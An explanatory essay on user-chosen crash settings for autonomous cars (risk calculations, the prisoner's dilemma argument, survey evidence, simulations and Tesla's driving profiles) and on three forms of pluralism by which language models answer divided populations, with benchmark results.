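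Contissa and colleagues partly agree. They think the manufacturer would be liable along with the user if a knob allowed an illegal choice, but should otherwise have no more liability than the maker of an ordinary car. On this view, the law should define the permitted range and users should choose within it. The law firm Alston & Bird (2017) suggested a similar approach for the United States, in which the federal road-safety agency could approve both a utilitarian and a self-protective program, and Congress could shield manufacturers and customers from liability for choosing either. This would remove much of the legal uncertainty but leave an injured pedestrian with fewer people to sue.

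### How selfish a setting could be

The strongest case for a legal limit comes from the inventors of the knob. They imagine a passenger who values their own life 99 times as much as a stranger's, a knob setting of 0.99. Going straight would certainly kill a pedestrian, while swerving would have only a 2 percent chance of killing the passenger. The weighted risks are 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for going straight and 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198 for swerving, so the car goes straight. In a hundred such accidents, going straight would kill a hundred pedestrians, while swerving would kill about two passengers.

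Contissa and colleagues doubt that the legal defense of necessity should excuse such a setting, because the danger to the passenger is remote compared with the pedestrian's certain death. They leave the limit to regulators or courts. A cap of 0.75, for example, would stop a car from doing something certain to kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a risk of death below 33 percent. But the public might be as divided about the cap as it was about the original question, and a cap has to be the same for everyone.

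The researchers also suggest that insurers charge more, or offer less coverage, to people who choose egoistic settings. Gurney expects that an owner who chose to hit the bus would need more coverage than one who chose self-sacrifice. This would help ensure that victims' families receive compensation, but it might not discourage many users. Suppose one car in a million faces such a choice each year, and the egoistic setting adds $5 million to the expected compensation when it does. The fair extra premium would be only $5 a year. If insurers charged enough to change people's behaviour, wealthier people could buy priority over pedestrians.

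The car could also adjust the knob itself. In *A genetic approach to the ethical knob*, Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues (2020) simulated cars that learned a setting from experience of collisions. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and varies the best-performing candidates, to improve a population of neural networks. They aimed to balance passengers' preferences against social values. This could prevent extreme settings, but someone would still have to decide how much the social values should count, and the more they count, the less the user's choice matters.

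### What happens to the even split

Suppose half of all owners choose egoistic mode and half choose altruistic mode. The manufacturer doesn't have to pick one rule for the whole fleet. A small swing in opinion changes the setting in only a few cars, much as it would change only a few decisions if officials decided separately. If both groups drive equally often and in similar places, about half of the accidents in scenario (b) will kill the passenger and half the pedestrian.

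Owners control their own cars, but many probably have views about other people's cars too. Someone who believes that cars should protect pedestrians wants other people's cars to do so as well, because their safety when they cross the road depends on settings that strangers chose. Pedestrians who don't own a car face the same risk and have no setting to choose. This doesn't settle whether most owners would choose egoistic mode, or whether a mandatory setting would serve everyone better.

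Many individually reasonable choices can also add up to a bad result. Thoma describes a car that must either stay in its lane, with a 0.3 percent chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1 percent chance of killing two. The car's passenger is safe either way. A cautious user might prefer to stay in the lane, to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such incidents, staying in the lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. If users split evenly between the two, about 250 would die. A regulator who looked at the total would have a strong reason to require changing lanes, although Thoma doesn't think the cautious user is irrational or immoral.

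The difficulty largely disappears when the consequences fall on the person who chose the setting. One of Millar's examples is an animal lover who would rather hit a wall than a deer. If they are alone in the car and nobody else is nearby, the public has little reason to decide for them, however evenly it is divided. If they have a child in the back seat, the setting also endangers someone who didn't choose it. A driverless taxi raises the further question of who controls the setting, since it could be either the passenger or the company that owns the car.

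## Who bears the harm when users choose their own setting?

A crash setting shifts danger between the people in the car and the people outside it, but doesn't prevent the accident it applies to. A setting that strongly favours one side can also raise the number of deaths. Most of the evidence on the size of these effects comes from calculations, surveys and simulations, and very little from accident records.

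### An illustration with invented risks

This example uses made-up risks. A car carries one passenger. If it swerves, the passenger dies with probability *P*, and if it goes straight, a third party dies with probability *T*. Suppose *P* and *T* are independent in each accident, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

With the ethical knob at *x*, the passenger's life counts *k* = *x*/(1 − *x*) times as much as a stranger's, so the car swerves when *T* is greater than *kP*. Take settings of 0.5 or more, where *k* is at least 1. If the passenger's risk from swerving is *p*, the car swerves with probability 1 − *kp*, or never if *p* is above 1/*k*. The passenger is in danger only when the car swerves, so their average risk per accident is

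∫ *p*(1 − *kp*) d*p*, from 0 to 1/*k*, = 1/(6*k*²)

If the third party's risk from going straight is *t*, the car goes straight whenever *P* is greater than *t*/*k*, which has probability 1 − *t*/*k*. The third party's average risk is therefore

∫ *t*(1 − *t*/*k*) d*t*, from 0 to 1, = 1/2 − 1/(3*k*)

For settings below 0.5, the two people swap places.

| Knob position | Passenger's average risk of death | Third party's average risk of death | Total |
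|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.482 | under 0.001 | 0.483 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0.6 | 0.074 | 0.278 | 0.352 |
| 0.75 | 0.019 | 0.389 | 0.407 |
| 0.95 | under 0.001 | 0.482 | 0.483 |
| Half of cars at 0.95, half at 0.05 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.483 |

Moving the knob from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the passenger's risk by more than half and raises the third party's by two-thirds, while the total rises by about 6 percent. At 0.95, the passenger is almost completely safe and the total is 45 percent higher than at 0.5. The formulas also imply that, compared with an impartial car, a car set to *x* kills 2*x* additional third parties for each passenger it spares, which is 1.2 at a setting of 0.6 and 1.9 at 0.95.

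The last row shows the evenly divided population, in which half of the owners protect themselves almost absolutely and half protect strangers almost absolutely. The fleet as a whole favours neither group, but passengers and third parties both face a risk of 0.241, compared with 0.167 if every car were impartial. The risk is higher because the two kinds of car make opposite mistakes, which add up instead of cancelling out. One kind hits a pedestrian to avoid a slight risk to its passenger, and the other drives into a wall to avoid a slight risk to a pedestrian. Milder disagreement does much less damage. If half of the owners chose 0.6 and the other half 0.4, each group's risk would be 0.176.

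The conclusion that both sides lose assumes that they face similar dangers, but in practice the passenger has a seat belt and an airbag. Suppose the passenger's risk of death from swerving is never more than 0.5, while the third party's risk still ranges up to 1. In 1,000 such accidents, impartial cars would kill about 167 passengers and 42 third parties. A fleet split evenly between settings of 0.95 and 0.05 would kill about 123 passengers and 233 third parties. Passengers as a group would be safer than under the impartial rule, but more than five times as many third parties would die, and total deaths would rise from about 208 to 356.

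### The prisoner's dilemma

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in a 2017 article that if owners of autonomous cars could choose their own crash setting, nearly all would end up with a selfish one, and that a mandatory setting would serve even selfish people better. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Hübner and White, 2018) sets out the argument step by step before criticising it. On this argument, each owner chooses between a car that protects its occupants above all and a car that minimises harm to everyone, which creates a prisoner's dilemma. In such a game, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates.

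We can use the illustration above to put numbers on the game. Two people each own a car. In an accident, each is equally likely to be the passenger in their own car or the third party in front of the other person's car. The table shows the first owner's average risk of death per accident. The risks are ranked in the order that Gogoll and Müller's argument requires.

| | Other owner's car is impartial (0.5) | Other owner's car is egoistic (0.95) |
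|---|---|---|
| First owner's car is impartial | 0.167 (second best) | 0.325 (worst) |
| First owner's car is egoistic | 0.084 (best) | 0.241 (third best) |

Switching to the egoistic setting lowers the first owner's risk by 0.083, whichever setting the other owner chooses, but raises the other owner's risk by 0.158. If both owners switch, each faces a risk of 0.241, compared with 0.167 if neither does.

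Gogoll and Müller use a different example, with three people in two cars. In *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on their article, Pan (2022) gives the expected deaths as one under the mandatory rule and 1.5 under selfish settings. These figures follow if one person travels alone, two travel together, and the accident must kill everyone in one of the cars. The mandatory rule always sacrifices the person who is alone. With selfish settings, the people in either car may die, so the average is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. Someone who doesn't know which seat they will be in has a one-in-three chance of dying under the mandatory rule and a one-in-two chance under selfish settings.

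On this argument, some owners are at first willing to sacrifice themselves for a greater number of people, but only if others would do the same for them. Once they see selfish owners taking advantage of that willingness, they switch to the egoistic setting too. If that is right, a population that starts out evenly divided between egoistic and altruistic settings won't stay that way, because only people willing to sacrifice themselves regardless of what others do would keep the altruistic setting.

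Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require one rule: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" They think self-interest alone justifies it. A person can't know which position they will occupy in a future accident, so they should assume they are equally likely to be in any of them. The rule that minimises total harm then gives them the best chance of survival. Hübner and White trace this reasoning to the economist John Harsanyi. If a person has a 1/*N* chance of being each of *N* people, their expected welfare equals the group's average welfare, so a purely selfish person would choose the rule with the highest average.

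But many people do know something about their future position. Someone who drives every day and rarely walks is much more likely to be a passenger than a pedestrian in an accident. In the illustration, a person who is the passenger in more than about two-thirds of their accidents would be safer if every car were egoistic than if every car were impartial, so self-interest gives them no reason to accept a mandatory impartial rule. The argument from self-interest works best for accidents between cars, where everyone at risk is in a similar position. Gogoll and Müller leave open whether pedestrians should be counted.

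Hübner and White object that the same argument would justify the "survival lottery", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Harris in which a computer picks healthy people at random to be killed so that their organs can save two or more patients each. Anyone who doesn't know whether they will one day need an organ has a better chance of survival with the lottery than without it, yet most people find it unacceptable. Hübner and White think this is because the healthy person was not involved in the emergency. They would likewise forbid cars to minimise harm by steering into an uninvolved person, such as a pedestrian on the pavement.

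Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, rejects user settings on a related test of consent. A customer can presume that a delivery driver agrees to bring a pizza, but not that the driver agrees to be run over so that the customer's car can avoid a truck. He also rejects mandatory settings, partly because the state would be making life-and-death moral decisions for people, and he doubts that a referendum, especially a close one, could settle the matter.

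For a divided public, though, the mandatory impartial rule has an appeal that doesn't depend on the contract argument. In the symmetrical illustration, it leaves both passengers and pedestrians safer than they would be if each half of the population chose the setting for its own cars. This is true even though neither half asked for the rule, since one wanted to protect the passenger and the other the pedestrian.

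### What people say they would choose

The prisoner's dilemma predicts that users will choose selfish settings. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) provides the best-known evidence for that prediction, from six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76 percent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the third, 259 people imagined themselves and a family member on board and rated how likely they were to buy different cars, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people.

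A fourth survey asked 267 people to divide 100 points among several kinds of car. A car that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to own, but only 33 as a car to buy for themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people approve of such cars and would like others to own them, but are less inclined to buy one.

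Approval in the surveys also depended heavily on the number of people at risk. When the car could save only one pedestrian by sacrificing its passenger, an average of 23 percent of respondents approved, whereas the running example assumes an even split over that case.

Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing a real choice of setting in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*. They asked 186 people in the United Kingdom and 346 in Japan which of four cars they would buy: one that always saved its occupants, one that always saved pedestrians, one that saved the greater number, or one that chose at random. In the UK, 45.7 percent chose the car that saved the greater number. In Japan, 56.9 percent chose the car that saved pedestrians. The researchers then asked people to imagine a young relative who would often be in the car, or who would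 often be on foot.

| Choice of car | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Save occupants, no relative mentioned | 23.4% | 15.6% |
| Save occupants, relative often in the car | 57% | 40.2% |
| Save pedestrians, no relative mentioned | 23.4% | 56.9% |
| Save pedestrians, relative often on foot | 50% | 74.3% |

These answers don't support the prediction that everyone will be selfish. Without the prompt about a relative, fewer than a quarter of people in either country chose to protect the occupants, though that share more than doubled in both countries when the prompt was included. Parents who drive their children to school are likely to think of them when they set a real car, and might choose their most selfish setting for those journeys.

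The same answers show that letting users choose can also shift harm from pedestrians to passengers. A rough translation sets "save occupants" at a knob position of 0.95, "save pedestrians" at 0.05 and "save the greater number" at 0.5, and leaves out the few people who chose otherwise. In 1,000 symmetrical accidents, the British choices would result in the deaths of about 205 passengers and 205 third parties. The Japanese choices would result in the deaths of about 325 passengers and 120 third parties, so pedestrians would be safer than under the impartial rule, but many more passengers would die.

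Studies using other methods have found more altruism than the purchase surveys suggest. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) reports a virtual-reality driving experiment in which participants sacrificed themselves in 52 percent of trials when this would save two people, and in roughly 70 percent when it would save five, six or seven. Some always saved themselves, some never did, and others switched to self-sacrifice as the number of other people grew. But no lives were at risk, and the participants were reacting to an emergency, whereas a buyer chooses in advance and may be thinking of a child.

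Krügel asked a representative sample of Germans about ordinary traffic situations in which a manoeuvre changes several people's risks without making any death certain. Participants were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users, which suggests that the dilemma may be less severe when the risks are small. But Bracanović cites a poll in which 64 percent of people said they would sacrifice even a child to save themselves. No single percentage can represent what users would choose, because the results vary too much with the number of people at risk, whether relatives are mentioned and how certain death is.

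In 2016 a Mercedes representative, Christoph von Hugo, told an interviewer that the company's self-driving cars would always put their owners first. Nyholm (2018) recounts in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* that there was a public outcry, and that von Hugo said his remarks had been taken out of context. Nyholm suggests that the objectors may not have expected to own a Mercedes. This would fit the surveys, in which people judge other people's cars by a stricter standard than their own. Nyholm also warns against basing policy on such attitudes, since few of the people surveyed have experience with self-driving cars and nobody asked them to justify their answers.

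### Whether a mandatory rule would put buyers off

Even if a mandatory rule reduces deaths per accident, it could increase total deaths by discouraging people from buying driverless cars. Bonnefon and colleagues raised this possibility after their sixth survey, in which 393 people rated their likelihood of buying a driverless car. The median rating was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required cars to minimise casualties.

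Takaguchi and colleagues call this the "utility paradox" and conclude that a personal setting may save the most lives. In their survey, 74 percent of British participants were initially likely to buy a driverless car. When they considered a rule that would apply to every car, the figure fell to 47 percent under the most popular rule, which was to save occupants. In Japan, it fell from 82 percent to 60 percent under the most popular rule there, which was to save pedestrians.

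A rough calculation shows why uptake could matter more than the crash rule. Suppose that human drivers cause 100 deaths a year in some region, that each driverless car removes 90 percent of the deaths caused by the car it replaces, and that driverless cars make up 75 percent of traffic. The driverless cars then cause 7.5 deaths a year. If one in ten of these involves a real choice between two people, which is probably too high an estimate, the crash rule affects 0.75 deaths. These would rise by 45 percent, or about 0.34 deaths, if every owner chose an egoistic setting of 0.95 instead of an impartial one. A mandatory impartial rule would prevent that increase. But each percentage point of traffic that stayed with human drivers would add 0.9 deaths, so the rule would do more harm than good if it reduced uptake by as little as half a point.

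The evidence that a mandate reduces uptake is weaker than the fall from 74 to 47 percent suggests. The 74 percent came from an opening question that specified no crash rule. By the time participants reached the questions about mandatory rules, they had read about cars killing pedestrians or occupants and had imagined a young relative in both positions. Some of the fall may come from thinking about fatal crashes, and buyers of a car with an ethics setting would have to think about them too. The survey included no question about how likely people were to buy a car with such a setting, so it didn't directly compare a personal setting with a mandatory one.

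Other answers in the survey partly fill this gap. Only 23.1 percent of British participants were unlikely to buy or undecided under every one of the three rules, so about 77 percent were likely to buy under at least one. If a personal setting let each of them have an acceptable rule, uptake might be around 77 percent, even after people had thought about crashes. But these questions were about a rule for every car on the road. Someone who would buy a car if all cars saved pedestrians might feel differently if their own car did and their neighbour's did not.

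The survey also estimated what the rules were worth to buyers. On average, British participants would have needed a discount of about £10,700 to accept a car that saved pedestrians instead of the greater number, and about £3,170 to accept one that saved occupants. Japanese participants valued the pedestrian rule at about £4,180 more than saving the greater number. These sums are enormous compared with the risks. If one car in a million faces such an accident each year, moving the knob from 0.5 to 0.05 in the illustration adds about one chance in three million to the passenger's annual risk of death. Paying £10,700 to avoid this over ten years implies that a life is worth more than £3 billion. Participants may have imagined far more frequent accidents or been expressing moral disapproval of the rule. Either way, their answers are a poor guide to what they would do when buying a car, because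 a crash setting would be one feature among many.

The uptake argument applies only while people can choose to keep driving themselves. Takaguchi and colleagues suggest that governments could start by allowing a personal setting, then require cars to save the greater number once driverless cars have replaced most others. The argument is also weaker for driverless taxis, because passengers may never learn which rule the company has chosen.

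A legal limit on the knob is a possible compromise, and Nyholm suggests that owners could still choose to be more altruistic than the law requires. In the symmetrical illustration, suppose regulators cap the knob at 0.5, the half of owners who wanted an egoistic setting stay at the cap, and the other half choose 0.05. In 1,000 accidents, about 325 passengers and 84 third parties would die. That total of about 408 is well above the 333 under a fixed impartial rule, but far below the 483 under free choice. The additional deaths would fall mostly on people in cars whose owners accepted the risk, although some would be children who had not accepted it themselves. A cap would not satisfy people who won't buy a car unless it puts their family first, so it would lose some of the uptake that makes a personal setting attractive.

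### Simulated owners and simulated traffic

Contissa and colleagues describe a preliminary simulation of how owners might adjust their knobs over time. It uses a public goods game, in which players secretly decide how many tokens to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players. With 1,000 players and a doubled pot, a player who puts in one token gets back only 0.002 of a token from that contribution, so each player does best by contributing nothing. The tokens stand for altruism and the pot for road safety.

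The simulation had 1,000 cars that started with random settings. It ran for 1,000 rounds, each with 1,000 accidents between one passenger and one pedestrian, and owners changed their settings in response to experience. The researchers varied a penalty attached to the individual's choice, which could represent a fine, a higher insurance premium or a guilty conscience. The population quickly became egoistic when the penalty was low and became altruistic when it was high. At a medium penalty, the settings converged more slowly.

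This supports Gogoll and Müller's prediction for a world without penalties, but it also suggests an alternative to a mandate, since a high enough price on selfish settings could have a similar effect. The simulation can't show what that price would be in pounds or dollars, or whether real owners would respond as the simulated ones did. The game's payoffs made selfishness tempting, so the drift to egoism at low cost follows from the assumptions and doesn't confirm them. The same caution applies to the self-adjusting knob that Iacca and colleagues simulated.

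These models cover only the moment when a crash is unavoidable. A car also distributes risk whenever it decides how closely to follow a van or how much room to leave a cyclist, and it makes such decisions thousands of times more often. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner for this kind of driving. At each step, the planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one creates for each road user, defined as the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected injury, on a scale from 0 to 1. It rules out paths above a maximum acceptable risk unless every path exceeds it. It then picks the remaining path with the lowest weighted sum of risk, discomfort and travel time.

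The risk cost combines several principles, including the average risk to everyone, the inequality between people's risks, and the worst injury anyone could suffer, however unlikely. Suppose one path gives the passenger a risk of 0.02 and a cyclist 0.10, while another gives each of them 0.07. The first path has a lower average risk, 0.06 rather than 0.07, but a difference of 0.08 between the two people. If the planner gives average risk and inequality equal weight and ignores the other costs, the first path has a risk cost of 0.14 and the second 0.07. The planner therefore chooses the second, which moves some of the cyclist's risk to the passenger. It also gives less weight to risks that people create for themselves by breaking traffic rules, but never ignores them completely.

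Geisslinger and colleagues tested these principles in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They report that planning selfishly for the passengers can leave weaker road users at higher risk. This result points in the same direction as the illustration, and the scenarios are much closer to real driving. The researchers fitted their injury estimates to American crash records, but they simulated the traffic and the collisions.

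A setting for everyday driving could therefore matter more to pedestrians and cyclists than one for rare dilemmas. It would also look much less like a moral choice. An owner who would hesitate to select "sacrifice pedestrians" might happily select "fast", and the car could then leave cyclists less room when overtaking. Geisslinger and colleagues' framework leaves room for adjustments by culture or even by individual, but they think the limit on acceptable risk concerns all road users, not only the people in the car.

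### Choices that are already on the road

Tesla's driver-assistance software, which a human must supervise, already lets drivers choose between more cautious and more assertive profiles. Some of these profiles allowed cars to roll slowly through stop signs at certain junctions when no one else seemed to be nearby. In February 2022, after discussions with the federal road-safety agency, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States and disabled the feature with a software update. The company said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. In October 2025, Tesla introduced a faster profile called "Mad Max", and the agency said it was seeking information from the company.

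In the 2022 recall, a regulator limited a driver's choice because it broke a rule that protects others, without waiting for evidence of injuries. The recall doesn't show how much harm the choice caused. To measure that, researchers would need the number of crashes and the distance driven under each profile, and a record of who was hurt. They would also have to account for the possibility that people who choose an assertive profile differ from other drivers or use it on different roads.

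Buying a sport utility vehicle for protection is an older way to gain safety at other people's expense, and there is better evidence for it. Bergmann and colleagues compare the participants who always saved themselves to people who buy one for this reason. Geisslinger and colleagues' injury model includes the physics. When two vehicles collide, each one's change in speed depends on the other's share of their combined mass. If a 1,000-kilogram car and a 2,000-kilogram car collide head-on, each travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, the lighter car's speed changes by about 67 kilometres an hour and the heavier car's by about 33. The people in the lighter car are therefore much more likely to be seriously hurt.

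Accident records show the same pattern in deaths. The economists Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer studied police-reported crashes in eight American states and estimated in 2014 that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds (about 450 kilograms) heavier raises the probability of a death in the struck vehicle by 47 percent. The economist Michelle White estimated in 2004 that for every fatal crash that occupants of large vehicles avoid, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving other people occur. This ratio is worse than any in the symmetrical illustration, where even a perfectly egoistic car kills only two additional third parties for each passenger it spares.

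These studies show that buyers' choices of protection have shifted deaths onto other people on a large scale, and that the market did not prevent it. They measure the effect of weight and size, so they can't be used to estimate the death rate from an egoistic crash setting. Car purchases may still be a better guide to how people would use a driving profile than their answers to a survey question about ten pedestrians, because people can buy a heavy car without having to state that they would kill a stranger to protect their family.

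## How can a language model answer for both halves?

A chatbot, unlike a car in a crash, can serve both halves of a divided population. Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways to do this. In Overton pluralism, the chatbot presents all reasonable views in one answer. In steerable pluralism, it answers from a requested perspective. In distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as the population does.

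Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on these and closely related aims, published up to October 2026. Only 29 specify both what a model should do about disagreement and whose opinions determine whether it has succeeded. Some of the 29 test more than one combination of aim and population, for a total of 38 combinations: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable pluralism and only four for Overton pluralism, the most familiar response, which is to set out both sides.

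### Both views in one answer

The Overton window is a term from politics for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. If *W*(*x*) is the set of all reasonable answers to a question *x*, and *M*(*x*) is the model's reply, the condition for Overton pluralism is

*M*(*x*) = *W*(*x*)

If a user asked whether assisted dying should be legal, the chatbot would give the case for and the case against. The condition depends on which answers are reasonable, not how many people hold each, so the reply would be the same whether opinion was split 50–50 or 70–30, and the developer would not need to know which side was ahead. The user would get no recommendation, which may disappoint someone who wanted advice.

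A population that splits evenly on a yes-or-no question can hold more than two views. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found six distinct viewpoints among Americans asked about gun control. About 61 percent of participants wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5 percent held a mixed position. A reply containing only these two views would cover a third of the viewpoints but about two-thirds of the participants.

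The gun question was one of 60 that the researchers put to 1,208 people. Each participant answered three questions in their own words, rated how well replies from eight language models represented their view, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with similar opinions. They counted a viewpoint as covered by a reply if its group rated that reply at least 4 out of 5 on average.

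On average, the models covered 39 percent of the viewpoints, and the eight models' replies together covered only 69 percent. Weighting viewpoints by the number of people who held them raised the average score to 48 percent, slightly below the 52 percent that a reply would earn by satisfying only the largest group on each question. The test is strict, because a reply can mention someone's view without making them feel represented. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

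A model can raise a reply's coverage by listing more views, including ones that almost nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend also measuring validity, the share of the views in a reply that people support. Suppose there are six reasonable views on a question, and a reply lists eight, including five of the six. Its coverage is 5/6, or 83 percent, but its validity is 5/8, or 63 percent. Low validity is a sign of false balance, in which a fringe claim appears beside serious ones as if it had similar support. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model could state how much support or certainty each answer has, although they note that language models struggled with this in 2024.

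An early design, *Modular Pluralism* (2024), draws the views from six small models trained on news and social media from the political left, centre and right. Each comments on the user's question, and a larger model summarises the comments in one reply. In an automated test of how many relevant values a reply reflected, this raised coverage by 28 percent for one large model and 50 percent for another, compared with the best alternative. Simply instructing a model to reflect diverse values did not reliably help and often produced formulaic "on one hand, on the other" replies.

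Ordinary training can also move a model in this direction. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* compares models before and after alignment training. It finds that the trained models' replies vary less but are longer, and combine information that had been spread over several of the original model's replies. A chatbot that gives every user nearly the same answer may therefore be giving everyone both views, and has not necessarily undergone preference collapse.

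### An answer from the side the user asks for

For steerable pluralism, the developer first chooses a set *A* of perspectives that users may request. For every perspective *a* in *A*, the model's reply *M*(*x*, *a*) to a prompt *x* must be consistent with *a* or follow from it. One user could ask for the Catholic case against assisted dying, and another for a liberal case in favour.

The size of each camp makes no difference here either. Users get a fuller and more coherent argument than a two-sided summary usually has room for, but they don't hear the other side unless they ask. Users who haven't made up their minds have no perspective to request, so the developer still needs a default.

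In *Modular Pluralism*, the large model picks the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and bases its reply on it. In one test, the system had to give the most common answer to American survey questions among a group, such as members of a political party or people with a certain level of education. The method raised ChatGPT's average accuracy from 53.1 to 56.4 percent. It helped more when the perspective was a value instead of a group, raising accuracy from 60 to 73 percent when ChatGPT had to judge whether a value counts for an action, against it or could count either way.

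A model can respond strongly to a request and still misrepresent the people it is supposed to speak for. To detect this, Wu and Bodhwani compare the model's answers with the group's real answers before and after steering:

improvement = distance from the group before steering − distance from the group after steering

In the Pew survey, 55 percent of conservative Republicans called assisted dying morally wrong, 22 percent called it acceptable and 23 percent gave neither answer. Suppose a chatbot normally gives each of these three responses a third of the time, but always answers "morally wrong" when asked to speak as a conservative Republican. Its distance from the group (the share of its answers that would have to change to match the group's) rises from 0.22 to 0.45. The improvement is −0.23, because the chatbot now attributes the majority's view to the whole group.

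Users can avoid some of these stereotypes by specifying values directly. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) turns two existing datasets into tests in which a model makes decisions according to a profile of several attributes, such as the weight given to authority and to care. Two people from the same party could receive different answers if their values differed.

Models can also adapt to a user's beliefs without being asked. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) collected about 1,200 Reddit threads on subjective questions, broke the comments into individual claims, and measured how many of these claims appeared in language models' replies. The replies included fewer of the claims when the prompt revealed what the user believed. A reviewer pointed out that Reddit users don't represent the general public, but this matters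 less for a comparison of replies to the same question with and without the user's belief.

If the same thing happens with assisted dying, an opponent who mentions their faith may hear fewer arguments in favour than a user who reveals nothing, and may still believe they have heard both sides. Someone who asks for the case against at least knows that the reply is one-sided.

### Each view in its share of conversations

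Distributional pluralism requires a reference population *G*. For every possible answer *y* to a question *x*, the model must be as likely to give that answer as a member of the population:

*P*(model answers *y* to *x*) = *P*(member of *G* answers *y* to *x*)

If opinion is split 50–50, about half of the users who ask about assisted dying would get a reply in favour, and the other half would get one against. Of the three forms, only this one depends on the size of each side, but a small error in measuring opinion changes only a few answers, as it would with 1,000 officials deciding separately.

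Each user hears only one view, even though the population as a whole hears both. If the 1,000 users are evenly divided, about 250 supporters and 250 opponents will hear their own side, and the other 500 will hear the opposite side. Two patients with the same illness could ask the same question on the same day and get opposite answers by luck. Apart from whether it is fair to decide by chance, chance here also determines which arguments a person hears, although the chatbot could easily have presented both sides.

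Sorensen and colleagues recommend this form mainly for simulating or studying a population, for example to try out a survey before paying for it. A researcher who draws 1,000 answers sees the whole distribution. They also point out that a model that matches a population will repeat that population's harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless the developer first restricts it to reasonable answers. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish between learning what people believe and deciding how a system should act on it. Even with an accurate estimate of public opinion, a chatbot doesn't have to give each answer as often as people hold it, and can instead tell every user that opinion is evenly divided.

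*Modular Pluralism* estimates the distribution by having the large model answer once for each small model's comment, then taking a weighted average of the results. Suppose the large model answers in favour of legalisation 90 percent of the time when given a comment from one community's model, and 10 percent of the time when given one from another's. With equal weights, the average is 50 percent. If the developer then splits the first community into two, each with its own model, and still weights all the models equally, the average rises to 63 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. The weights should therefore reflect the size of each community, but a community with no model is left out whatever the weights are.

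Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, describe a more detailed method that needs no survey answers for training:

1. A language model decides which of education, religion and ethnicity are relevant to the question. Age and gender are always included.
2. The method combines these attributes into groups and estimates each group's size from public statistics. If 40 percent of a country is Catholic and 30 percent has a degree, it assumes that 12 percent are Catholics with degrees. A language model then removes implausible combinations.
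3. For each group, a model invents a typical person and writes several different perspectives that people in that group might have.
4. A model answers the question from each perspective. The method averages these answers within each group, then across groups.

The researchers tested the method on 28,763 combinations of a survey question and a country, covering 131 countries. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the predicted and actual answers, which is zero for a perfect match.

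| Model that answers | Told only the country | *Modular Pluralism* | *Demographic Pluralism*, groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.287 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.276 |

The new method performed best with all four models. Its advantage was greatest on questions where no answer had more than 60 percent support, which made up 57 percent of the total. On these, the other methods tended to put too much weight on one answer. Using one perspective per group instead of several raised the average distance for smaller groups from 0.27 to 0.38 in the countries where the researchers could check those groups against real survey responses.

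The remaining errors are large. On a question with two answers, a distance of 0.27 is about the gap between an even split and one of 80–20 or 85–15, depending on which logarithm the formula uses. A developer can't use a method with errors this large to determine whether a population is evenly divided. Weighting every group equally also worked slightly better than weighting groups by size, apparently because the predictions were worse for larger groups. Wu and colleagues say the estimates should not replace surveys.

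When survey results are available, a developer can train a model on them directly. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on the percentages of Americans who chose each answer to political survey questions. The average distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions held back from training. Jo used a different measure, so these figures aren't comparable with the table's. In a separate experiment, a model trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability, so matching a population on one task can damage a model's performance on others.

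These experiments mostly measured the probabilities that models assign to multiple-choice answers. A model could divide its probability between "legal" and "illegal" as the public divides and still argue for the same side whenever someone asks its opinion in conversation. A developer who wants a chatbot's replies to match the population has to test those replies.

### When the model has to judge or act

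A balanced reply also doesn't guarantee that a model will be neutral in other tasks. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions with two defensible answers, including moral dilemmas, political controversies and matters of taste. Where records of people's answers existed, it generally used questions on which no more than 70 percent had given the same answer.

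Each model first answered the questions itself and could say that the matter was debatable. As a judge, it compared two short arguments, one for each side, and could declare a tie. In another version of the judging task, it scored each argument separately from 0 to 10. Two copies of the model also debated each other for three rounds, and a third copy decided who had won.

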